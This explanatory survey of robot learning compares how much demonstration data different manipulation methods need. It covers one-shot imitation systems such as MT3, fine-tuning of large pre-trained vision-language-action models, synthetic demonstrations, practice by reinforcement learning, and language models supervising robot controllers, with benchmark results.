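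The leaderboard also doesn't test new kitchens. According to the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), its entries run in the kitchens used for pre-training, so the scores measure new combinations of skills in familiar surroundings. On RoboDojo, simulator errors cause some of the failures. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) found that in 7 of 40 attempts by one model, faulty contact physics flung objects away at up to 6 metres a second. Excluding those attempts raised the model's success rate from 40.0% to 48.5%. The correction did not change the ranking of the eight RoboDojo models examined, and it raised a much weaker model's score only from 5.2% to 5.3%, so the low scores are mostly genuine.

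### A supervisor instead of more demonstrations

Since September 2026, the largest gains on these benchmarks have come from adding a general AI model to the robot rather than from more demonstrations. *Body and Soul* (2026) left Xiaomi-Robotics-1 unchanged and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supervise it. Across the same 200 RoboCasa365 scenes, successes rose from 115 to 141. Half of the net gain came from the new multi-step jobs, where supervision turned 15 failures into successes and two successes into failures. EmbodiedRSI, which also keeps its robot model frozen, reports 71.3% on those jobs, nearly twice the score of Axiom-0. A robot model that fails at a new job can therefore already have many of the movements it needs but lack a way to put them in order and detect when a step has gone wrong.

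General models have also done well without relying on a demonstration-trained policy. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes an earlier test of GPT-6 Astra, whose general training included some robot recordings. With no further robot training, it succeeded in 22.5% of RoboDojo attempts, more than any pre-trained policy then on the leaderboard. It almost never succeeded at tasks that demanded precision, where Xiaomi's 100,000 hours had helped most. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) reports a 35.7% success rate for RoboDawn without any task-specific training. DM0.5, a policy trained on the benchmark's full set of demonstrations, scored 19.3%.

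Letting the robot practise raises the scores further and may reduce the weakness in precise work. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), an agent tries each task in new simulated scenes and rehearses a solution before the test. On seven RoboDojo tasks, including plugging in a charger, it averaged 78.3%, against 24.9% for the strongest policy trained on demonstrations. The comparison favours the agent because the policy could not practise. Trial and error also costs far more on a real robot than in a simulator.

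These results support Li and Brock in that robots did become more general when something other than demonstrations supplied the structure of the task. But they also count against Li and Brock, because in most of these systems that structure came from a model trained on enormous amounts of general data, not from constraints written by an engineer.

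## How far can a robot get with one demonstration per task?

A robot arm at Imperial College London learned 1,000 simple tasks from one demonstration each and succeeded in 78% of its attempts. It could do this because engineers had built in knowledge that a large policy has to learn from data, such as how to adjust a movement when an object is in a new place. That knowledge holds only for certain kinds of task, and a robot that relies on it probably gains less from extra demonstrations than a neural network does.

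### How MT3 copies a demonstration

*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (MT3), which splits each task into an alignment phase and an interaction phase. The gripper first moves to a good starting position near the object, and its path there hardly matters. It then does the job, such as pushing a plug into a socket, where the exact movement matters a lot.

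The demonstrator brings the gripper to the starting position and then records only the interaction, at 30 samples per second. For each demonstration, MT3 stores one image with depth information, a short description of the task and the series of gripper positions. MT3 does not train a policy on these demonstrations, so teaching it a new task only requires storing another one.

When someone asks for a task, the robot takes four steps:

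1. It looks for the most suitable demonstration. Software keeps only those that show the same action on the same kind of object, such as "open bottle". It then compares the 3D shape and position of the object on the table with the stored ones and picks the closest match.
2. It estimates how far the object has moved and turned since the demonstration.
3. It moves the gripper to the matching starting position.
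4. It replays the recorded movement from there, without looking again.

The middle two steps come from an earlier method called Trajectory Transfer. Vitiello, Dreczkowski and Johns (2023), in *One-Shot Imitation Learning*, reasoned that the gripper should start in the same place relative to the object as it did in the demonstration. Let $O$ be the pose of the object (its position and orientation, written as a matrix) and $G$ the starting pose of the gripper. Then

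$$O_{\text{test}}^{-1}\,G_{\text{test}} = O_{\text{demo}}^{-1}\,G_{\text{demo}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad G_{\text{test}} = T_\delta\, G_{\text{demo}}, \qquad T_\delta = O_{\text{test}}\,O_{\text{demo}}^{-1}.$$

The robot needs only $T_\delta$, the change in the object's pose between two images, so it can handle objects for which it has no 3D model. If a mug has moved 20 centimetres to the right, the gripper starts 20 centimetres further right. If the mug has turned by 30°, the gripper's starting point rotates 30° around the mug.

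The estimate of $T_\delta$ has to be accurate. Vitiello and colleagues replayed demonstrations of ten tasks about 1,500 times from deliberately wrong starting positions and worked out that average success falls to about half when the estimated orientation is off by 2° or the estimated position by 2 centimetres. Small rotation errors matter this much because the camera is about 80 centimetres away, so a 2° turn around the camera can shift the gripper by 2.8 centimetres.

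Their best pose estimator was a network trained on simulated objects. With it, the robot averaged 78% success over the ten tasks, with ten attempts at each. It grasped a mug and a can every time but inserted a plug only twice. DOME, an earlier method that also needs one demonstration, averaged 56%. The estimator assumes that objects turn only around a vertical axis, as they do when someone moves them on a table. When the team tried to estimate every kind of rotation, the estimates were too inaccurate to use.

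### Three demonstrations against 50

Dreczkowski and colleagues ran 3,450 attempts on a real robot to find out what each part of MT3 contributes. They compared it with four alternatives that replace some or all of its steps with behaviour cloning.

| Method | Moving into line | Handling the object |
|---|---|---|
| MT3 | retrieved demonstration and pose estimate | replay |
| Ret-BC | retrieved demonstration and pose estimate | neural network |
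| BC-Ret | neural network | replay |
| BC-BC | neural network | another neural network |
| MT-ACT+ | one neural network for the whole movement | the same network |

To help the networks, the team generated 1,000 simulated approach movements per demonstration for those that had to learn alignment, and chose the best network size for each amount of data.

In one experiment, the robot learned 12 tasks from 1 to 50 demonstrations each. The tasks covered four skills with three objects per skill, and the team held back two more objects per skill to test generalisation. Objects could appear anywhere in an 80 by 45 centimetre area, turned by up to 180°. MT3 did better with three demonstrations per task than every other method did with 50, both on the taught tasks and on the new objects.

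Each success rate comes from 36 attempts at taught tasks or 24 attempts with new objects. With 36 attempts, a measured rate of 80% could reflect a true rate from about 65% to 90%, so the size of any single gap is uncertain. MT3's lead is still convincing because it came first at every amount of data.

BC-BC and MT-ACT+ use the same kind of network, so comparing them isolates the effect of splitting the movement in two. BC-BC did better. Dreczkowski and colleagues report that, across all the split methods, data efficiency improved about tenfold when there were fewer than ten demonstrations per task. This is a rare direct measurement of how much data an inductive bias can replace.

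Another experiment spread a total of 150 demonstrations over 10, 30 or 50 tasks. With more tasks, MT3 did better on new objects, because it had more objects to choose a match from, but worse on the taught ones. With fewer demonstrations of each object, it sometimes had to choose between the right mug in a very different position and a different mug in a similar position. MT-ACT+ improved on both new and taught objects. With 150 demonstrations spread over 50 tasks, it did about as well as it had with 600 demonstrations of 12 tasks. This fits the evidence from much larger datasets that adding variety helps more than adding demonstrations of the same tasks.

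### A thousand tasks in 17 hours

For the large test, the team recorded one demonstration of each of 1,000 tasks on one robot in 17 hours. The tasks used 402 objects and ranged from stacking bowls to zipping a suitcase. Each test scene had 5 to 20 irrelevant objects, and the team varied the lighting and turned the target object by up to 45°. The robot attempted every task twice.

It succeeded in 78.25% of these 2,000 attempts. The robot also tried 100 tasks with new objects of familiar kinds, such as a different kettle to put in the sink, again twice each, and succeeded in 68%. With only 200 attempts, the true rate for new objects could be between about 61% and 74%. MT3 cannot carry out an action that nobody has demonstrated.

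Success was above 80% for wiping, stirring, placing and grasping, where being slightly off rarely matters. Plugs and small keys were difficult because they need millimetre accuracy. The pose estimator relies mostly on an object's overall shape, so it sometimes missed a kettle's spout, and the robot turned the kettle the wrong way round. Putting a book into a backpack often failed because the robot had to lift the flap with the book, and flaps that look alike can differ in stiffness.

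An evaluator assigned causes to the failures on taught tasks. The right-hand column converts the published shares into numbers of failed attempts, out of 435.

| Cause | Share of failures | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimate of the object's pose | 23.9% | 104 |
| Unsuitable demonstration retrieved | 22.3% | 97 |
| Object not separated correctly from the scene | 19.5% | 85 |
| Movement failed, usually because the object sat differently in the gripper | 29% | 126 |

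The shares add up to about 95%, and the paper does not account for the other 23 failures. About two thirds of the failures (286) happened before the robot touched the object, when the software was finding it, matching it or judging its position. If better vision had turned all 286 into successes, the success rate would have been about 93%. The real gain would be smaller, since some of those attempts would have failed during the movement.

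### What the comparison with RT-1 leaves out

Seventeen hours for 1,000 tasks is about one minute per task, including time to change objects. At the same pace, collecting RT-1's average of about 175 demonstrations for each of those tasks would take nearly 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Using one demonstration per task saves most of that time, but the two systems also differ in other ways.

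MT3's tasks are smaller than RT-1's. Each is a single interaction, and when it involves a tool or an object to put down, the robot starts with it already in the gripper, held exactly as in the demonstration. RT-1's most common kind of instruction, moving one object next to another, would be two MT3 tasks, picking up and putting down. But MT3's tasks are more varied. Four skills made up 96% of RT-1's instructions, while the six most common groups in MT3's list, such as placing, inserting and pouring, make up 62%.

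Longer jobs need a planner that puts the tasks in order. Dreczkowski and colleagues gave the language model Grok 3 a list of the skills MT3 had learned and asked it for plans, without running them on a robot. Asked for toast on a plate, it listed the right three skills in the right order. Asked for a cocktail, its plan had the robot pour from a measuring cup before picking it up. Newer general models are much better at supervising robots, so planning may no longer be the main obstacle.

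The count of 1,000 demonstrations also leaves out the data used to train MT3's vision software. Grounding DINO, which finds a named object in a picture, learned from large collections of labelled images. The shape-comparison and pose-estimation networks learned from simulated objects. Edward Johns, who directs the Imperial laboratory, described the simulated data as part of "the robot's brain" in an interview with Koetsier for *Teaching robots like humans*. None of this training used robot demonstrations, so it took no operator time, but MT3, like a VLA, still relies on far more data than its 1,000 demonstrations.

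The experiments did not test MT3 against a policy like RT-1. The networks it was compared with were trained from scratch on at most 50 demonstrations per task, with no pre-training on a large robot dataset. MT3's 78% and RT-1's 97% on familiar instructions come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly.

### Where more data should win

Dreczkowski and colleagues expect ordinary behaviour cloning to overtake MT3 when demonstrations are plentiful. The split methods improved quickly between 1 and 10 demonstrations per task and levelled off near 50. MT-ACT+ started far behind but improved fastest between 10 and 50. The team's explanation is that a single network first needs data to learn that a task consists of an approach and an interaction, but nothing in its design then stops it from improving further.

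A more basic limit of retrieval is that it can't combine demonstrations. If the right movement lies halfway between two stored ones, MT3 replays one or the other, whereas a network can blend what it has learned from many demonstrations and from other tasks.

The team did not find how many demonstrations per task a network needs to overtake MT3, and said the number would depend on how many tasks there are and how similar they are. RT-1's 175 demonstrations per task is 3.5 times the largest amount tested, so MT3 might already be behind at that scale. But collecting 100 demonstrations for each of 1,000 tasks would take about 1,700 hours at MT3's pace. MT3 could therefore remain the better choice for a large number of undemanding tasks, even if a network with enough demonstrations does better on each of them.

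Some newer systems still use retrieval but don't simply replay the demonstration. *ReGIL* (2026) uses retrieval from a single demonstration to guide the robot's own practice, but in an insertion task it retrieved the wrong part of the demonstration because some scenes looked alike. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) gives a retrieved demonstration to a vision-language-action model as a rough plan, so it needs the large pre-training that MT3 avoids.

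### Correcting a movement while it runs

MT3 can't detect errors once it starts replaying a movement, so if a mug slips in the gripper, the robot continues as planned. The RT-1 and π0 policies react to such errors because they keep taking in new images as they work.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *POIL*, showed that a robot can react without learning from more demonstrations. A vision model finds the part of the object that matters for the task, such as a mug's handle, and the system follows ten points on it with several cameras. At each moment the controller gives every point $i$ a target velocity

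$$v_i = \dot x_i^* + \eta\,(x_i^* - x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the point's current position, $x_i^*$ is the nearest matching position in the demonstration, and $\dot x_i^*$ is the speed at which the point moved there. The last term pulls the point back whenever it strays, and a larger $\eta$ pulls harder. The controller then finds the single movement of the gripper that comes closest to giving all ten points their target velocities. Kim and colleagues proved that for a rigid object the final approach reaches the goal from almost any starting orientation.

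The first tests were in simulation, where the controller had the exact position of every point. It succeeded in all 100 attempts at each of four tasks, including from starting positions far from the demonstration. A policy trained on 50 demonstrations also succeeded every time near its training positions, but further away its success rate fell to 84% at hanging a mug on a rack and 57% at putting a book on a shelf.

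The complete system, which has to find the points itself, did less well. In simulation, after a demonstration with an upright mug, it succeeded in 39 of 50 attempts to hang up a mug that was lying on its side. Seven of the 11 failures happened because the software didn't find the handle. On a real robot, with a person placing the mug in the gripper, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Three of the four failures happened because it lost track of the points. Feedback can therefore replace blind replay, but the system still depends on accurate vision, and vision errors also caused most of MT3's failures.

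### Following contact instead of a path

MT3 and POIL both copy a path, while Li and Brock's robot copies a sequence of contacts. A drawer slides along its rails, so a robot can open any drawer by pulling and letting the rails guide its hand. Li and Brock call a feature like the rails an environmental constraint. Their robot stores which constraints to follow and in what order, but not the distances or angles.

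To teach the robot, a person guides its arm through the task once while a sensor in the wrist records forces. Software splits the recording wherever the gripper opens or closes, the force changes sharply or the movement pauses. Each piece becomes one of four kinds of behaviour: moving freely, sliding across a surface, moving along a line, or turning around an axis. To lock the filter handle into a coffee machine, the robot uses its camera to move the handle to the machine, slides it across the surface until it drops into the slot, and turns it until it is tight.

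A single recording often doesn't show what constrained the movement. An object that moved in a straight line may have been in a groove, or it may have slid across an open surface and happened to go straight. To find out which, the robot replays the demonstration and pushes sideways halfway through. If it can't move sideways, the object is in a groove.

The robot also uses the stored sequence to detect errors. If a key should have dropped into a keyhole but the robot senses no change in contact, it stops and asks for help. A person then guides the arm past the problem, and the system adds that correction to the sequence without retraining.

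Li and Brock's robot reached a success rate of at least 90% on each of the seven tasks, in some cases only after corrections.

| Task | Object used in the demonstration | Other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion puzzle | 10/10 | 20/20 |
| Door lock with key | 20/20 | 0/20, then 15/20 after one correction and 20/20 after two |
| Coffee machine | 10/10 | not tested |
| Latches | 10/10 | 29/30, with a new grasping demonstration for each latch |
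| Drawers with handles | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Picking up and inserting a shaped part | 9/10, then 10/10 after one correction | 0/10, then 3/10 and 9/10 after further corrections |
| Screwing a leg onto a tabletop | 9/10 | not tested |

"A single demonstration" slightly overstates the result, because the robot failed every time on the new lock and the new shaped part until a person corrected it. Still, two or three short corrections are very little data.

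In the coffee machine test, Li and Brock gave the robot the wrong axis of rotation, shifted by 10 centimetres and tilted by 20°, to see how it handles errors in what it has learned. The robot sensed the resistance, updated its estimate of the axis as it turned, and succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. A version that followed a fixed path failed every time because the forces quickly exceeded the safety limit.

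They compared their method with others only on the insertion puzzle, in which the robot must push a part into a board and turn it past hidden pins. Zhao and colleagues introduced ACT with their ALOHA robot. VINN copies the action recorded with the most similar image in its dataset.

| Method | Demonstrations | Part inserted, same puzzle | Puzzle completed, same puzzle | Puzzle completed, two new puzzles |
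|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/20 |
| VINN | 30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/20 |
| ACT | 30 | 5/10 | 0/10 | 0/20 |
| Diffusion Policy | 30 | 6/10 | 0/10 | 0/20 |
| Trajectory Transfer | 1 | 10/10 | 9/10 | 0/20 |
| Li and Brock | 1 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 20/20 |

The more informative comparison is with Trajectory Transfer, the method that MT3 builds on, because the learned policies had little data and no force readings. Trajectory Transfer nearly always solved the puzzle used in the demonstration but never solved the others, whose pins sit at different angles. Li and Brock's robot turns the part until it slips past a pin, whatever the pin's angle. Replaying a demonstration therefore works when an object is in a new place but can fail when a new object needs a different movement, and using contact to guide the robot can solve that problem.

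### The price of built-in structure

Li and Brock's robot needs conditions that a home might not provide. They put textured stickers on objects so the camera could recognise them, and they fixed locks and boards in place. They also set some limits by hand for each kind of object, such as a maximum force of 5 newtons for door locks and 25 for drawers. They say the method would fail at writing or drawing, where the shape of the movement is the goal, and it can't handle peeling, grinding or soft objects. They suggest using learned policies as a fallback for tasks that the four behaviours don't cover.

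MT3's assumptions are looser, so it covers far more tasks but does each one less reliably. Johns told Koetsier that the laboratory's methods currently suit smooth movements that need an accuracy of about half a centimetre, with objects that stay still. He expects more simulated training data to extend the methods to more precise work.

Li and Brock disagree with Dreczkowski and colleagues at Imperial about how long robots will need built-in structure. Li and Brock think robots will always need it for contact, and doubt that a network could discover it from data. Dreczkowski and colleagues see it as a choice that depends on the budget, and prefer behaviour cloning when data is plentiful and varied. Neither side has tested its view with a large dataset, since the most any rival policy received was 50 demonstrations per task.

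Johns also makes a practical case for learning from one demonstration. Someone who buys a robot will want it to do things the manufacturer never thought of, and the manufacturer won't spend a month collecting data for one customer. He doubts Goldberg's plan to have working robots gather the data, because people won't buy many robots until they are useful. Johns has a stake in the argument because his laboratory works on fast learning, but his point about customers holds even if large datasets produce better robots, since a general policy would still have to learn each new customer's tasks from very few demonstrations.

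## How can a large pre-trained model learn a new task from less data?

A developer can pre-train a model once on a large and varied collection of data, then teach it each new task with a few hours of demonstrations or less. This approach requires the huge datasets that supporters of scaling call for, but it is meant to bring the data needed for each new task closer to that of MT3, which needs one demonstration because engineers built so much into it. Pre-trained models do learn new tasks from little data, but this usually depends on more work elsewhere, in pre-training, simulation or hours on a robot.

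A simple sum shows when paying up front makes sense. If pre-training takes $P$ hours of recordings and each new task takes another $c$ hours, a developer who teaches $n$ tasks uses an average of

$$\frac{P}{n} + c$$

hours per task. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 learned from about 110,000 hours in its two general training stages, and its developers then taught it new tasks with about 9 hours each. For four tasks, the average is about 27,500 hours per task. For 1,000 tasks it is 119 hours, and at around 12,000 tasks the general training costs no more per task than the fine-tuning does.

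Suppose a model without the general training needed 100 hours of data per task, as π0 did for its hardest jobs even after pre-training. Xiaomi's model would then save as much data as its pre-training used after about 1,200 tasks, including any for which other developers fine-tuned it. GEN-1 went further, using about one hour of robot data per task after half a million hours of pre-training.

### Nine hours per task

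*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* tested fine-tuning on four tasks that were missing from the company's own robot recordings. The robots had to pack a phone, which takes two coordinated hands, load laundry into a washing machine, refill a printer with paper, and pack a box according to instructions about several objects. The team fine-tuned three models on the same 36 hours of demonstrations and gave each ten attempts at every task.

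Xiaomi's model succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts and π0.5 in 16 of 40. Counting partly finished attempts, Xiaomi's model completed 90% of the steps on average, compared with 66% for π0.5. Xiaomi's model refilled the printer in 7 of 10 attempts, while neither of the other models managed more than 2. Its overall lead is unlikely to be due to chance, although the results for single tasks are rough. All three models improved when the team trained them on the full 144 hours of demonstrations.

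The size of the pre-training set may not explain the whole gap. The two models have different networks, and the team fine-tuned them differently. Xiaomi's model had also learned from the company's own robot recordings, so it was probably more familiar with the test robots. The tasks were missing from those recordings, but the 100,000 hours from handheld grippers cover homes, commercial premises and industrial sites, and may well show people loading washing machines. In Generalist's comparison for GEN-0, success rose with pre-training even when fine-tuning used only 5.6 hours of task data, which is better evidence that pre-training itself reduces the data a new task needs.

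### One video of a person

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HOST*, replace the hours of demonstrations with a single video of a person doing the task. The model takes the video as an extra input, and its weights don't change. While the robot works, the model repeats three steps:

1. It estimates how far the robot has got through the demonstrated task, which picks out the part of the video that comes next.
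2. It predicts what the robot's own cameras should show once the robot has done that part.
3. It computes the arm movements that would produce those images.

To teach the model to follow a demonstration, the team mostly used pairs of robot recordings of the same task. One recording serves as the demonstration video, and the model learns to reproduce the other. The two rarely run at the same speed, so software first matches their frames by progress through the task instead of by time. A version that received the whole video at once succeeded in 21% of attempts. Showing the model only the part of the video that matched the robot's progress raised the rate to 45%. Also training it to predict the robot's counterpart to the next part of the video, instead of a fixed stretch of time ahead, raised it to 62%.

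That 62% is HOST's average on tasks whose skills were missing from its training data, with 20 attempts per task on a two-armed robot. Teaching a task took 29 seconds on average. Chen and colleagues compared HOST with models that had learned from the same robot recordings. The best of these succeeded in about 17% of attempts when given only a written instruction. The best earlier method for imitating a single video reached about 19%. A VLA called Wall-OSS reached 56% after fine-tuning on 50 teleoperated demonstrations per task, which took more than four hours to collect and train on.

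Fine-tuning also made the models worse at older tasks. On seven tasks that the models had already mastered, Wall-OSS kept 43% of its original success rate after learning a new task, and π0.5 kept 20%. HOST kept almost all of its original success rate because its weights stay the same. Mixing old demonstrations into the fine-tuning data might have reduced the other models' losses.

HOST's ability to learn a task from a single video depends on a lot of earlier training. The model had learned from 193,462 robot recordings, about 1.5 times as many as RT-1 had. They covered 229 tasks, or about 845 recordings per task. It had also learned from 5,847 videos of people, each paired with robot recordings of the same task, and the team built it on Wan2.2, a model that could already generate video. When Chen and colleagues skipped the training on pairs of robot recordings, HOST performed poorly, and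 its success rose steadily as they added more recordings. RDT-1B likewise learned new skills from one to five demonstrations after training on more than a million others.

HOST saves data compared with the fine-tuned models. It learned from the same 193,462 robot recordings as they did, plus 5,847 human videos. If each new task saves 50 teleoperated demonstrations, about 120 new tasks offset the added videos. The saving may be smaller for work that needs careful control of force, which a video doesn't show. Chen and colleagues have tested HOST on only one type of robot.

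### Signals from the robot's own position

A vision-language model can name a banana in a photograph, but its training taught it little about where the banana is in centimetres, so demonstrations have to teach it distances as well as the task. *ROSA* (Wen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) teaches some of this with data that needs no operator. A script moves the robot at random within safe limits and records camera images together with the gripper's position, its angle and whether it is open. The model is then trained to output these values as seven numbers, in the same format as an action, when given an image and the question "What is the current state of the robot?" The training mixture contains one such example for every four from demonstrations.

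Wen and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks.

| Demonstrations per task | Success without robot-state data | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.6% | 25.7% |
| 100 | 52.3% | 63.7% |
| 200 | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| 400 | 86.1% | 88.0% |
| 500 | 90.5% | 92.1% |

The gain shrinks from 11 points at 100 demonstrations to less than 2 at 500. By linear interpolation between the points in the middle column, however, the extra signal is equivalent to about 40 more demonstrations per task at 100, 200 and 400. Saving 40 demonstrations matters much more to a laboratory with 100 than to one with 500.

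On a real WidowX arm, the method raised success from 43% to 85% on four tasks with new objects, new containers or distracting objects. Each figure covers 40 attempts. The gain was larger than in simulation, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of lighting and clutter in the real world.

ROSA reduces the human work per task by replacing some of it with a small amount of unattended robot time. Images from scenes unrelated to the test tasks helped as much as images from relevant ones, so a laboratory could reuse one set of recordings for many tasks. But more robot-state data isn't always better. When the team doubled its share, success with 100 demonstrations fell from 63.7% to 58.7%.

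### Marking the object to pick up

Some demonstrations serve mainly to teach a policy which object an instruction refers to. *Choose What to Manipulate* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate object detector for this. The detector draws a box around the target in the camera image, and the policy only has to learn to handle whatever is inside the box. The policy is a modified Diffusion Policy, far smaller than a VLA, with a pre-trained image network.

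The team compared it with a policy that had the same network and the same 1,600 demonstrations per task but received its instructions as text. Among similar-looking objects, the policy with boxes scored 88% to 95% on four tasks, and the text policy scored 40% to 63%. OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tuned on the same data, scored 37% to 60%. The scores combine steps completed with speed, so they aren't success rates. The text policy also had an easier test, because it was tested only on objects from its training data.

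Wu and colleagues trained 76 policies on different amounts of data to find out how few demonstrations a task needs. In one task, halving the demonstrations for each kind of object clearly hurt performance when there were 4 kinds, but made almost no difference when there were 16. They recommend about 50 demonstrations for each of 16 kinds, or 800 per task, which gave a score of about 85%. The benefit of adding kinds of object levelled off, and a curve with a ceiling fitted the results better than a power law.

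The method moves part of the learning into the detector, which needs labelled images instead of demonstrations. Labelled images take much less work to produce, especially with the team's handheld gripper, which has a laser pointer. The person collecting data points the laser at the target and says its name, and software then outlines the object in every frame. If the detector can't recognise an object, the robot will still need new labels or a better detector.

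Relying on a detector also means the policy can fail when the detector does. To reduce this risk, the team showed the policy the first marked image throughout the task. When they deleted the box from 60% of later frames, the score fell from 90.5% to 80.8%. Without the first image, it fell to 25.7%.

### Demonstrations made by machine

*RDGen* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) generates robot demonstrations without using any from humans. A policy learns in a simulator, by reinforcement learning, to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. It receives the positions of the object and the target as numbers, so it doesn't have to interpret images. On the real robot, a vision-language model reads the instruction, and Grounding DINO, the detector MT3 also uses, finds the objects. The system records its successful runs as demonstrations for training a VLA.

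π0 learned better from these recordings than from teleoperated ones. It put a cube into a box in 8 of 10 attempts after training on RDGen's recordings and in 6 of 10 after training on teleoperated ones. With a cola bottle, the results were 10 and 7. Altogether that is 18 successes in 20 against 13 in 20, a difference that could be chance. The motions themselves differed clearly. On the cube task, the average jerk, a measure of how abruptly the gripper's acceleration changes, was more than five times lower than in the teleoperated recordings. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that cleaner demonstrations make a task easier to learn.

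RDGen shifts the work from operators to simulation and engineering. The team had to design rewards for approaching the target and penalties for collisions, standing still and straying from a direct path. They say the method doesn't readily extend to jobs such as folding clothes or tightening screws. The original controller succeeded in all 20 of its real runs, so π0 gave the robot no new ability on the cube task. Training a VLA on the recordings becomes worthwhile if one network can learn many such skills and work without the separate detector.

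*Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning* (Fu, 2026) describes Real2Render2Real, a method that turns one human demonstration into many. A person scans the objects from several angles and films one demonstration of the task. Software builds 3D models of the objects, tracks how they moved, and adapts the movement to new starting and finishing positions. It then renders images of a robot making each movement, with matching actions. After about ten minutes of human work, one consumer graphics card produces demonstrations 27 times as fast as a person teleoperating a robot.

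This comes close to a real reduction in human effort, and it uses no robot. But the variety of the data grows less than the number of demonstrations. Software can change the positions and the appearance of the scene, but every copy is based on one person's way of doing the task with the scanned objects. The method also doesn't simulate forces between objects, so the copies can't show an object slipping or jamming.

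### Practice after imitation

Removing a robot's last failures with more demonstrations takes a lot of effort, and practice can take less. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP in *π*0.6*. The company first trains a VLA on demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task by itself, and a person takes over to correct it when necessary.

A second network, called a value function, estimates how well an attempt is going at each moment. The training software uses these estimates to label each action as better or worse than expected, and the policy learns from both kinds of labeled actions. When the robot is put to work, the software prompts the policy only for the better kind, so the robot learns from its failures without copying them. According to *Physical AI*, practice on the robot alternates with training away from it, so developers can check each new version before continuing.

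With RECAP, the model folded laundry in homes, assembled boxes and made espresso with a professional machine. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. On the curve fitted to Xiaomi's results, halving the failure rate takes about ten times as much pre-training data. The two results come from different models and tasks, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much practice can substitute for pre-training data.

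RECAP requires robot time and human supervision, and each task needs its own practice. The work of pre-training is shared across all later tasks, while practice at making espresso may do little for laundry. Task-specific practice is easy to justify for a company that wants one job done reliably thousands of times a day, but harder to justify for a household robot with hundreds of rarely used skills.

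Existing demonstrations can shorten the practice a model needs. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with OpenVLA in a simulator. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on 2,000 demonstrations. They then trained another copy by reinforcement learning and penalised it when its choices strayed from those of the first. The penalty faded to zero over the first 300,000 steps of practice. Their tests in unfamiliar conditions changed the images, the instructions or the required motions.

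| Training | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 82% | 62% |
| Practice only, 1 million steps | 75% | 64% |
| Practice only, 2 million steps | 92% | 77% |
| Practice with the penalty, 1 million steps | 93% | 77% |

The demonstrations therefore halved the practice the model needed. Success improved most over imitation when a change affected the motion, rising from 46% to 79%. Simply starting the practice from the model that had learned by imitation worked less well, reaching 69% success in unfamiliar conditions after a million steps.

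Even the shorter practice would be a burden outside a simulator. A million steps make 12,500 attempts of 80 steps each, which would take 46 hours at OpenVLA's speed of about six actions a second. Resetting the scene by hand for 30 seconds after each attempt would add more than 100 hours. The total is far more than the nine hours of demonstrations per task in Xiaomi's test, though a robot that resets its own scene would need much less human time.

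### No demonstrations at all

General-purpose language models can control a robot without any demonstrations of the task, as GPT-6 Astra did in some of its RoboDojo attempts. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tests this ability with AA-Robotics-Sim, in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The research preview has ten household and industrial tasks, and each model gets a few practice episodes.

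A model's performance depends strongly on how it connects to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move the robot. It concluded that current models can't control humanoids without such a controller. Developers usually train these controllers in simulation, so a humanoid that needs no demonstrations still depends on a lot of earlier training.

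Built-in commands can play a similar role. Fu's thesis also includes CaP-X, a set of tests in which language models write programs to control a robot. Average success across models was highest when the programs could call high-level commands, and it fell as the models had to build movements from more basic ones. On seven tasks, the programs still did worse than those of human experts. A system that feeds results back to the model so it can revise its program came close to the success rate of the experts' programs on several tasks. It also matched or beat some fine-tuned VLAs, without any data for the tasks. Those results came partly from structure that engineers had written into the commands.

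In the sum at the start, a general model makes $P$ enormous and reduces $c$ to a few practice attempts. Robot developers don't have to recover most of $P$, because people who use the same models for writing and programming already pay for it.
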